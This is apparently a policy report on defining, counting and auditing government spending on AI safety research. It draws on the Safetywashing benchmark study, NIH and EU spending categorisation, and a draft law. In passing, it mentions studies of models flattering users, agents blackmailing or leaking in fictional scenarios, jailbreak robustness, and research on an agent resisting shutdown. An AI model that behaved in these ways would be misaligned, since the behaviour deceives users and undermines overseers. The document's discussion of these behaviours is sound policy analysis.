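*Safetywashing*, by a team led by Richard Ren and Steven Basart of the Center for AI Safety, is the best-known attempt to settle these cases with data. The team took 26 chat models and combined each model's scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, into one capability score. They used the weighting that captured the most variation between models (about 71 percent of it).

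They then ranked the models on each safety benchmark and measured how closely that ranking matched the capability ranking. The correlation can range from minus 100 percent, when one order is the reverse of the other, to 100 percent, when the two are identical. They treated anything below 40 percent as low. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
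|---|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral rules | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answers questions meant for research on supervision | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Treats groups alike in simulated decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Refuses harmful requests despite human-written jailbreaks | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
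| Doesn't repeat the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it tested rose with models' general capabilities. A developer could raise those scores by training a bigger model and then advertise this as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

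Measures within the same topic gave different results. In robustness, accuracy on naturally confusing photographs had a 97.9 percent correlation with ordinary image recognition, while resistance to deliberately altered images had a correlation of minus 41.8 percent. For calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the correlation was 95.5 percent using the Brier score, a common measure, and 20.1 percent using the root mean square calibration error. The Brier score adds calibration error to a term that shrinks as a model gets more answers right, so a more accurate model tends to score better even if it is no better calibrated.

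*Safetywashing* is persuasive about benchmarks but less useful to a funder assessing grants. It compared finished models, and a correlation across models doesn't show what any one research project did. If every leading lab adopted a successful safety technique, the most capable models would all have it, and scores on the safety benchmark would start to rise with capability because the research had worked. The paper also notes that researchers could then move on to other problems. It left out transparency research, which had no well-established benchmarks, so its results can't help a funder decide whether interpretability work counts as safety research.

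Later work suggests that the correlations aren't stable. Wang and colleagues ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a general knowledge test. The share of harmless records that a model correctly labeled safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU, down from 0.85 for the first nine models tested. Scores on two of the benchmarks seemed to be negatively correlated in results for seven models (−0.64), but the relationship vanished with 18.

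Wang and colleagues also found that models with more general knowledge tended to do better at customer service tasks but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that in Google's Gemini 2.5 generation, the larger Pro model flattered users more than the smaller Flash model, scoring 1.94 against 1.71, where higher is worse. In the next generation the order reversed, with Pro slightly better at 1.46 against 1.53. These results cover only one family of models and come from a different test from the 2024 one, but a rule that classified flattery research by its correlation with capability might have to be rewritten with every generation.

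Safety work can still have a separate effect. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, finds that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced vulnerability by much more than one would expect from general improvements in capability.

### How often reviewers agree

The 75 percent agreement on ETO's 256 double-checked articles is weaker than it sounds, because two people guessing at random would also agree fairly often. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.5 if half of the articles were about safety and about 0.4 if 30 percent were. People and a language model reached a kappa of 0.81 when they had to decide only whether a scientific method was AI. ETO drew partly on safety-related conferences and workshops, so its sample probably had more borderline cases than an ordinary set of AI grants.

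Still, AI safety research may not be unusually hard to identify. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, tested a classifier for cybersecurity papers. It found 75 percent of the relevant papers, and 80 percent of its tags were correct. ETO's safety classifier did about as well, at 80 and 73 percent respectively, though the tests weren't identical. US agencies already report cybersecurity research as a budget category, and nobody seems to think the category's unclear boundaries make the figure worthless.

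Cybersecurity papers are easier to classify because authors and editors label them as such when they post them online, and the classifier learned from those labels. No such label existed for AI safety, so ETO's staff applied a draft definition to papers and revised it over several rounds. A funder could do the same with old grants before any money depends on the answers, and use disagreements between reviewers to find where the definition needs clarifying.

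### Three ways to write the rule

A rule based on stated aim counts a project as safety research if its stated main purpose is safety. The rule is easy to apply when the funder makes the award, and it resembles the OECD's usual approach to research budgets. But it also admits any project whose application convincingly claims a safety aim. *Safetywashing* names grant applications as one source of safetywashing, and says that people often accept a paper as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote it. A funder could also exploit the rule by asking existing grant holders to add a paragraph about safety to their next reports.

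A topic list takes some of the decision away from the applicant. ETO's version requires safety to be the main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end of a paper on something else isn't enough. The link to safety must also be direct. A paper on a more efficient training method doesn't count, even though accuracy has some bearing on robustness, and neither does a paper whose relevance is unclear. Capability work on a listed topic, such as RLHF that only makes a chatbot more popular, still counts.

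The people who write the list have the best chance to exploit it, because they can choose topics that their agency already funds. Lists also go out of date. In the conference data, tests for dangerous abilities and research on deception were almost absent until after 2022, so a list from 2020 might have missed both.

A rule based on expected effect would count a project only if it is expected to improve safety by more than its added capability alone would. Suppose that, across existing models, each extra point of capability comes with half a point on a safety test. If a new method raises capability by 4 points and safety by 5, capability accounts for 2 of the 5 and the method gets credit for the other 3. This rule comes closest to what supporters of a safety share want to fund. But much of the field has no such test, and where one exists, the funder has to classify grants years before anyone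 can run it on the results.

Applicants could also choose the measure or the models that produce the result they want. Using a Brier score would lead to the opposite conclusion from using a calibration error on the same topic. In about a quarter of random groups of seven from Wang and colleagues' 18 models, two unrelated safety measures had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Systems that do nothing useful can also score well on some measures. On R-Judge, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

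These hypothetical projects show how much the choice of rule matters:

| Project | Stated aim | Topic list (ETO's) | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising users' ratings of a chatbot, "to improve alignment" | Counts | Counts | Probably doesn't count |
| A hospital's check for bias in its triage software, as medical research | Doesn't count | Counts | Probably counts |
| Detecting network intruders, "to counter AI-driven attacks" | Counts | Doesn't count | Unclear |
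| A theory of why an AI agent might resist being shut down | Counts | Counts | Nobody can measure it yet |

The topic list looks like the best basis for an audit, because an auditor can check a grant against it without guessing at motives or predicting results. Evidence about effects could still help the funder revise the list. If scores on a topic keep rising as models become more capable, the funder has reason to ask whether companies would do that work anyway.

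### Broad or narrow

One argument for a broad definition is that AI already causes harm, such as when a biased system denies somebody a loan. Because this harm is visible, a funder can find out whether research reduced it. More capable models won't necessarily be less biased, since most of the bias benchmarks in *Safetywashing* had low correlations with capability. The same research methods often help with other risks too. An auditor who can see why a model rejected a loan application is better prepared to find out why another model lied. A safety budget that ignored existing harms would probably also be harder to defend in a parliament.

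Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make a more fundamental objection to letting AI safety specialists define the term. They point out that in engineering, safety means preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in hazardous ways, which usually means protecting people and the environment. They argue that AI developers and safety organisations have replaced this definition with vaguer ideas such as alignment, and have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to the public. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy the experts' job ends with measuring the risks. A test based on the engineering definition, tied to a specific use and an agreed level of risk, could exclude much general alignment research while including work on the brakes of a self-driving lorry.

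The choice of reviewers could affect which projects count as safety research as much as the wording of the definition does. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that over 80 percent of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics community. About 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the two communities. A funder that recruited reviewers through one community's contacts would probably get few people from the other, and the reviewers might apply their own field's definition without noticing.

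Supporters of a narrow definition worry that a broad one lets governments meet the target with work they already fund. A funder could reach a third on a broad count while spending nothing on the extreme risks behind the original call. Research on some of those risks is very scarce. Of the 2,328 safety papers counted in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, nine were about control, meaning ways to keep a system in check even if it is working against its overseers, though more of this research may appear outside conferences. Risks that haven't happened yet also lack what present harms have, which is victims who can complain, sue and vote.

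A narrow definition seems better for a funding minimum justified by extreme risks, since a broad one would let a government meet the minimum with fairness or privacy projects instead of research on loss of control. That doesn't make bias research less deserving of money. A government that cares about both could reserve separate shares, say 10 percent for misuse and loss of control and 5 percent for bias and privacy, so that neither field could use up the other's.

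## The budget category, reporting duty and audit a target would need

A topic list can be enough to decide whether a single grant counts as safety research. Checking whether an agency has met a target also requires decisions about which programmes make up the total, how to count projects that are only partly about safety, and who checks the result. Those decisions can change the reported share more than any likely change in what the agency funds.

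### One budget with five safety shares

Suppose a government spends $1.6 billion a year on AI research. Half of it, $800 million, goes to core research, where AI itself is the subject. Of that, $40 million goes to projects entirely about safety, $120 million to projects partly about safety, and $640 million to core projects with no safety component. Another $600 million pays for the use of AI in science. The last $200 million pays for AI in security, such as software that spots intruders on a network.

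| What counts as safety ($ million) | What counts as the total ($ million) | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-only projects (40) | All AI research (1,600) | 2.5% |
| Safety-only projects (40) | Core research (800) | 5% |
| Safety-only projects and half of mixed ones (100) | Core research (800) | 12.5% |
| Safety-only projects and all mixed ones (160) | Core research (800) | 20% |
| The same, plus security (360) | Core research and security (1,000) | 36% |

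The spending is identical in every row. Under the first count, the government would have to move another $493 million into safety research to reach one third, while under the last it already exceeds that target by $27 million. Counting security makes such a large difference because it adds the same amount to both the safety total and the overall total, which always raises a share below 100 percent.

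### Fixing the totals before the year starts

The law can leave the details of the definition to a topic list, as long as the agency has to publish the list before each fiscal year and can't change it until the next. A general statement of purpose would be too loose. Hourihan's *Eight Ways Congress Can Help U.S. Researchers Drive AI-Powered Scientific Breakthroughs* describes all basic AI research as aimed at making AI "safer, more reliable, and explainable". By that description, most of the $800 million could count as safety research.

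The agency should have to list the programmes that make up the total against which the safety share is measured. Core research is probably the best base, because it most directly changes what AI systems can do. Using all AI research instead would double the amount a one-third floor requires, from $267 million to $533 million, mostly by including chemists and biologists who use AI. But a narrow base gives officials a reason to move programmes out of it. If they reclassified $300 million of core research as AI in science, the safety-only share would rise from 5 to 8 percent. One defence is to keep counting any programme removed from the list for three years after its removal.

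Safety spending is best counted as obligations, because each one comes with a signed award that lists a recipient, a title and an amount. An auditor can then match every dollar in the safety total to a document. A budget request is only a proposal, and an appropriation usually covers a whole account or programme without showing which projects will get the money. Outlays can lag by years, since an agency may still be paying out a five-year grant long after it is too late to correct a shortfall.

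Counting obligations can distort a single year's share, because an agency may commit all five years of a grant at once. The floor should therefore apply to a three-year total. Agencies also cancel grants, so the count should subtract any money they take back. Otherwise an agency could meet the floor by signing safety grants in September, at the end of the US fiscal year, and cancelling them in October.

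### How the NIH counts research by topic

Changing only how mixed projects are counted moves the share of core research from 5 to 20 percent. The NIH and the European Union have both faced this problem on a large scale and chose different rules.

Congress told the NIH in 2006 to build a tool for categorising its research. The NIH says that until then, each of its 27 institutes and centres had sorted its grants by its own definitions. The new system began with 215 public categories for fiscal year 2008 and had 332 for 2025, according to NIH (2026).

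The National Academies' *A New Vision for Women's Health Research* (2025) describes how the NIH assigns projects to categories. For each category, experts draw up a weighted list of terms from a shared thesaurus. Software then compares the terms in each project's title, abstract, aims and public health statement with the list. If the overlap passes a threshold, the project goes into the category. The NIH sets each threshold by trial to limit both wrong inclusions and wrong omissions.

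The NIH then publishes the projects in each category with their costs. It counts every project in full in every category it fits, because it sees no accurate and uniform way to divide the cost. The NIH gives the example of an imaginary project called "Depression in older men with diabetes", which would count in full under depression, aging, mental health and diabetes. The category totals therefore add up to more than the NIH's budget.

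Under the NIH's rule, the safety share of core research in the invented budget would be 20 percent. If a government reserved separate shares for loss of control and for bias, one project could count in full toward both. The NIH can tolerate double counting because it does not budget by category, so nobody gains money when a project is counted in one. A floor would tie money to the categories, and applicants and officials would soon learn which words the software uses to categorize projects.

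The NIH's women's health category shows the problems that can arise when staff divide project costs by hand. Each institute used its own approach to charge between 1 and 100 percent of a project to the category, and could charge 50 percent for basic science when it didn't know the right proportion. The National Academies committee found many grants in the category that didn't appear to be about women's health at all. The NIH estimated women's health spending of $4.6 billion for fiscal year 2024, roughly 10 percent of its appropriation. The committee calculated that women's health received 7.9 percent of grant funding in 2023, down from 9.7 percent ten years earlier. Even the committee's figure was probably too high, because it included the full amount of grants that were only partly about women's health.

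In 2025 the NIH switched the category from manual counting to software. NIH (2025) acknowledges that the manual method had overcounted some projects. Because the old and new figures aren't comparable, the NIH stopped reporting the old ones on its spending page and provides them only on request by email. It handled a later change better. When it revised its method in fiscal year 2025 to reduce double counting, it recalculated the two previous years for every category whose figure changed by 2 percent or more as a result. A safety floor would need the same kind of recalculation, because otherwise an agency could reach the floor by changing its method and nobody could tell.

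### How the EU counts climate spending

The EU committed to spending at least 20 percent of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action. To measure this, the European Commission counted 100, 40 or 0 percent of each type of spending toward the target, depending on how much it expected the spending to help. It adapted the method from OECD markers for development aid, which were meant to give only a rough indication.

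In 2021 the Commission reported that it had met the target by spending €216 billion, or 20.1 percent of the budget, on climate. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) puts the real share at about 13 percent. More than 80 percent of the €72 billion difference was in farming. For example, the Commission treated a fifth of certain payments to farmers as tied to environmental rules and applied the 40 percent coefficient to that fifth, so it counted 8 percent of the payments, or €17.5 billion, as climate spending. The auditors thought the right figure was zero, partly because farmers who broke the rules often got only a warning.

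Counting a small percentage of a very large programme can thus add more towards a target than many real climate projects. The equivalent for AI would be to count 8 percent of all spending on AI in science as safety research because grant holders have to follow a responsible-use policy. In the invented budget, that would add $48 million, more than all the safety-only projects combined.

The auditors also found that similar projects got different coefficients. A railway had a coefficient of 100 percent under one EU fund and 40 percent under others. Late in the period, the Commission applied its newer coefficients to older transport and energy projects, which raised that fund's climate spending from €11 billion to €21 billion. Without the extra €10 billion, the reported total would have been about 19.2 percent, below the target. Yet when the auditors had asked for lower coefficients in rural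 development, the Commission answered that the method had to stay stable.

The amounts also weren't comparable. The Commission mostly added up planned or committed money without subtracting what went unspent. For one social fund, it instead used actual spending, but included €1.5 billion from national budgets. The EU reported meeting its target by about the same amount.

Research spending had its own floor. The preamble to the law for Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme, called for at least 35 percent to go to climate action, close to the share AI researchers have proposed for safety. The auditors examined 24 of the programme's projects and judged nine of the coefficients unreasonable, because the projects had a weaker link to climate than the Commission claimed. Those nine coefficients alone overstated climate spending by around €0.3 billion.

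The EU required each country to devote at least 37 percent of its allocation from the pandemic recovery fund to climate. To handle mixed projects, it let countries split a measure into parts with different coefficients. The European Court of Auditors' *Green transition* (2024) found that countries did this inconsistently. Croatia separated out the structural work in its building renovations and gave it no climate credit, while the three other countries in the sample didn't split similar measures. Slovakia gave climate credit to the salaries of people managing the fund. Of 55 measures and parts of measures the auditors checked, 19 had coefficients that weren't fully justified.

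The Commission put the recovery fund's planned climate share at 42.5 percent. The auditors thought the coefficients for new buildings, railways and electricity grids had probably overstated climate spending by €34.5 billion. Subtracting that amount leaves a share of about 37.1 percent, almost exactly the minimum.

The recovery fund is also evidence that a floor can do some good. The auditors concluded that the target prompted countries to include climate measures in their plans. Some of these measures would probably have happened without the target, since the countries the auditors visited generally chose projects that other EU funds typically paid for or that were already awaiting funding.

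For 2028–2034 the Commission has proposed a 35 percent target for climate and environment together, with a single list of coefficients in law for every type of spending. According to the European Court of Auditors' *EU budget 2028-2034* (2026), this should make the counting more consistent, but the figures would still be estimates rather than actual spending, and some coefficients still look too high. A single public list lets critics dispute specific items, and the campaign group ClientEarth wants to revise more than 100 in the proposal.

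### A rule for mixed projects

Counting a fixed fraction of every mixed project is simple, but it is most generous to the projects with the least safety work. A project that spent 1 percent of its money on a safety test would get the same credit as one that spent half. At the EU's 40 percent, the invented budget would have a safety share of 11 percent. If the agency counted mixed projects at half, it could reach one third by adding a small safety test to $333 million of its other core research. The amount counted as safety would then be 40 + 0.5 × (120 + 333) = $267 million, with hardly any new safety work.

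An agency should split a project's cost only where its budget is already split. The NIH reports large multi-component grants by subproject. If a university centre got $10 million, including $3 million budgeted separately for an interpretability group, $3 million would count. For a grant without separate budgets, the agency should apply the primary-purpose rule and count the whole cost if safety is the main aim, or none of it otherwise. This rule overcounts some grants and undercounts others, so the errors partly cancel out, whereas counting every grant with any safety content in full can only overstate the share.

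If $50 million of the $120 million in mixed projects were mainly about safety, the official share would be $90 million out of $800 million, or about 11 percent. The agency should publish that figure together with the 5 percent for safety-only projects and the 20 percent for all projects that include some safety work. Those two shares depend on the topic list, but not on anyone's judgment about a project's main aim.

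### Making relabelling visible

Publishing the range also helps expose relabelling, where an agency raises its share by reclassifying work it already funds. New safety programmes would usually raise both the broad count and the safety-only count. If the broad count climbs from 20 to 60 percent in two years while the safety-only count stays at 5 percent, the agency has probably been adding safety language to ordinary grants.

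Other remedies make relabelling harder. The agency should label each award when it signs it and change the label later only to correct an error, which it should explain publicly. People whose programmes have to meet the floor shouldn't assign the labels. When the topic list changes, the agency should recount the previous two years under the new list, as the NIH did, and use that list to measure progress.

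An agency could appear to increase safety funding by relabelling existing grants when it renews them. For example, it might report $200 million of new safety awards, of which $150 million renews grants it had previously labelled as other research. Some of those projects may have changed direction, but an auditor should read them before they count as safety research. Publishing the amount relabelled at renewal would cost almost nothing.

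These measures do not stop applicants from presenting other work as safety research. Reviewers can check the work plan and budget, which are harder to disguise than the abstract. If a proposal is described as a study of deception but its budget covers only training a faster model, reviewers should reject it.

### Publishing and auditing the awards

The agency should publish the amount and label of every award in both totals, along with the matching topic from the list for each safety award. Outsiders cannot check a single percentage on its own. *Using the NIH Research, Condition and Disease Categorization Database for research advocacy* describes how three senior psychiatrists took 428 schizophrenia projects from the NIH's published data and rated how likely each was to help patients within 20 years. All three judged 71 percent of the projects very unlikely to do so. They agreed well on which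 projects were very unlikely to help but poorly on which were likely to, so auditors should probably check only whether a grant is about safety and leave judgments of its promise to the experts who choose grants.

The National Academies committee's recount is a good model for the audit. *Committee Analysis of National Institutes of Health Grant Funding* (Al-Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how two teams separately sorted the same 800 grants. They disagreed on about 8 percent, and a third reviewer settled those cases. The committee first tried to automate the sorting of the remaining grants with a scoring formula based on more than 430 keywords, but the formula misclassified too many grants in a small trial. A language model did much better, reaching about 97 percent overall accuracy after the committee reviewed the cases where the model and the human labels conflicted.

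But overall accuracy can be misleading for a small category. The same model found only 86 percent of the grants that were about women's health. If an agency makes 600 awards and 40 are about safety, a program that labels every award "not safety" is 93 percent accurate. An auditor should therefore check how many safety awards the software misses and how many of its safety labels are wrong.

People also seem to be better than software at deciding which awards count. In *National Institutes of Health funding for venous thromboembolism research*, which is about blood clots in veins, two human reviewers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.95, while agreement among the two reviewers and a language model was 0.71. Blood clots are much easier to define than AI safety, so software could help an auditor find doubtful awards but shouldn't make the final decision.

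Secret research can't go on a public list, so the simplest treatment is to leave it out of both totals and give the figures to auditors and legislators with security clearance. The EU's proposed 35 percent target also leaves security and defence out of its base. The cleared auditors would need to see the whole secret AI budget, including the parts unrelated to safety, because an agency that classified $200 million of its other core research would raise its public safety-only share from 5 to 6.7 percent.

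One office should collect the figures and apply the same definitions to every agency, as the NIH does for its institutes. In the United States, the office that coordinates NITRD already gathers AI spending by agency and could do this. It should finish within six months of the end of the fiscal year, and the auditors within another six. The auditors should report to the legislature, since an agency has little reason to draw attention to its own mistakes.

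### What happens when an agency misses the floor

The most sensible consequence of missing the target is to carry the shortfall forward. If a three-year floor requires $800 million and the agency obligates $720 million, it owes an extra $80 million in the next three years. It should be able to ask for a waiver when too few proposals are good enough, as the genome institute can. Cutting the agency's AI budget as a punishment would be perverse, because cuts to other AI research raise the safety share without adding any safety research.

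A dollar minimum alongside the percentage would stop the agency from meeting the floor through such cuts, but Congress has to protect the minimum too. In its 1998 appropriation for the National Science Foundation, Congress reserved $40 million for research on plant genomes. The text of that appropriation in the U.S. government's 1999 budget also contains a clause that proportionally reduces floors set in earlier laws when Congress provides less money than those laws allowed. Such a clause is reasonable when Congress cuts the whole budget, but it would create a loophole if an agency could use it after choosing to cut its own AI research.

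Budget officials could also check an agency's plans before releasing its money. OpenOMB's *Extension Activities* shows the White House budget office releasing money for two agriculture programmes ten business days after it receives a plan of expected obligations by type of spending. The office could release part of an agency's core AI money on the same terms, once the agency had shown how it would meet the floor. The amount held back would have to be small and the wait short, or researchers could lose months of funding over a paperwork dispute.

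### What the counting would cost

Reading the awards would cost little. Suppose an agency makes 600 core AI awards a year and two people each spend half an hour on every full application, for a total of 600 hours. If they disagree on 8 percent of the awards, as the women's health teams did, a third person might spend another 48 hours on those. At $100 an hour, the total comes to about $65,000, or less than 0.01 percent of an $800 million budget.

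Setting up the system takes more work. Hundreds of NIH experts helped develop its methods and choose its terms, and the definitions need revising as science changes. People who can do this may also be scarce. Hourihan warns that funding and staff cuts threaten the federal offices with expertise in measuring research. An agency given a reporting duty without the staff for it would probably produce late or careless figures.

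Delay is a bigger problem than staff time. The NIH assigns categories in bulk once a year, months after it makes the awards. Ross (2026), in *Added NIH spending category predictions for recent grants*, explains that this left so many gaps in the Grant Witness database that its team began predicting the categories itself. The NIH published its figures for fiscal year 2025 on 23 June 2026, nearly nine months after the year ended. It gave no estimates by category for 2026 or 2027, citing changes in the administration's priorities. Labelling awards at signing would remove most of the wait. Even so, auditors would finish checking 2028 spending only in late 2029, and the agency could start making up a shortfall in 2030.

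A target can also harm research in ways that don't appear in a budget. A strong project just outside the topic list may lose to a weaker one inside it, and researchers may steer toward topics that obviously count. Tighter rules against relabelling make this worse, because they leave less room for work that doesn't fit a label. A modest minimum share limits the harm, since the agency can still fund the best work on other topics with the rest of its money.

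### Current law and the SAFE AI grants bill

The US bill that comes closest to this subject is H.R. 6402, *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (2025). It would have the National Academy of Sciences set up a grant programme for safe AI models and safe AI research. Within a year of enactment, the Academy would have to send two committees of Congress a detailed proposal, including a budget for running the programme and a request for money based on the number of grants. The bill doesn't set a sum or a percentage share.

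The bill also leaves "safe AI" undefined, although the Academy would have to develop guiding principles with public comment and identify areas that need more research. The proposal would have to cover how to judge whether grant holders achieved what they promised, which most calls for a fixed share don't require. But the bill doesn't require a yearly report or an audit. Because the Academy is an independent organisation, its grants might not appear in any agency's research total unless somebody decided to include them.

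Representative Kiley of California introduced the bill on 3 December 2025, and the House sent it to its science committee the same day. LegiScan, which tracks bills, lists no amendments. As of July 2026, PolicySoup still showed the bill in committee with no recorded activity. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

Congress has already written several of the provisions a target would need into laws on other subjects. Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 284c* reproduces a law that limits what the NIH may obligate for administration to 5.5 percent of its appropriation. In a few sentences, the law defines administrative expenses and lists the units it exempts. Another law requires the President to request money for agricultural research, education and extension in a single budget line, according to OpenJurist's *7 USC 7614c*. A similar line for AI safety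 research would at least show legislators how much the President was requesting.

### What an agency could do now, and the shortest workable law

An agency could do most of the counting without a new law. It could publish a topic list and a list of core AI programmes, label its new awards, and post the labelled awards with their amounts. The NIH considers new categories every year and could add one for AI safety. It also has a second set of topic labels, made by AI and checked by experts. These reflect the central themes of each award and might be a starting point for a primary-purpose count. NITRD could ask agencies for a safety figure, as it does for advanced wireless research, and a congressional committee could ask GAO to check the result, as happened with nanotechnology.

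An agency could also adopt a floor as its own policy, but its next director could drop it. Only a law can bind future officials and make an agency carry a shortfall forward. Congress would benefit from a year or two of published figures before writing such a law, because nobody yet knows what share agencies spend on safety.

The shortest law that outsiders could verify might read:

> Over every three fiscal years, the agency shall put at least X percent of the money it obligates under its listed core AI programmes, and at least $Y million, into awards whose main aim is on its list of safety topics. The agency shall publish both lists before each fiscal year. Within six months after the year ends, it shall publish every award counted in either total and the amount of each, minus any money the agency has taken back. GAO shall audit the figures. The agency shall add any shortfall to its next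 three-year minimum.

The first three sentences would let anyone with a spreadsheet recalculate the share. Congress would also learn from GAO's audit whether the labels were right.
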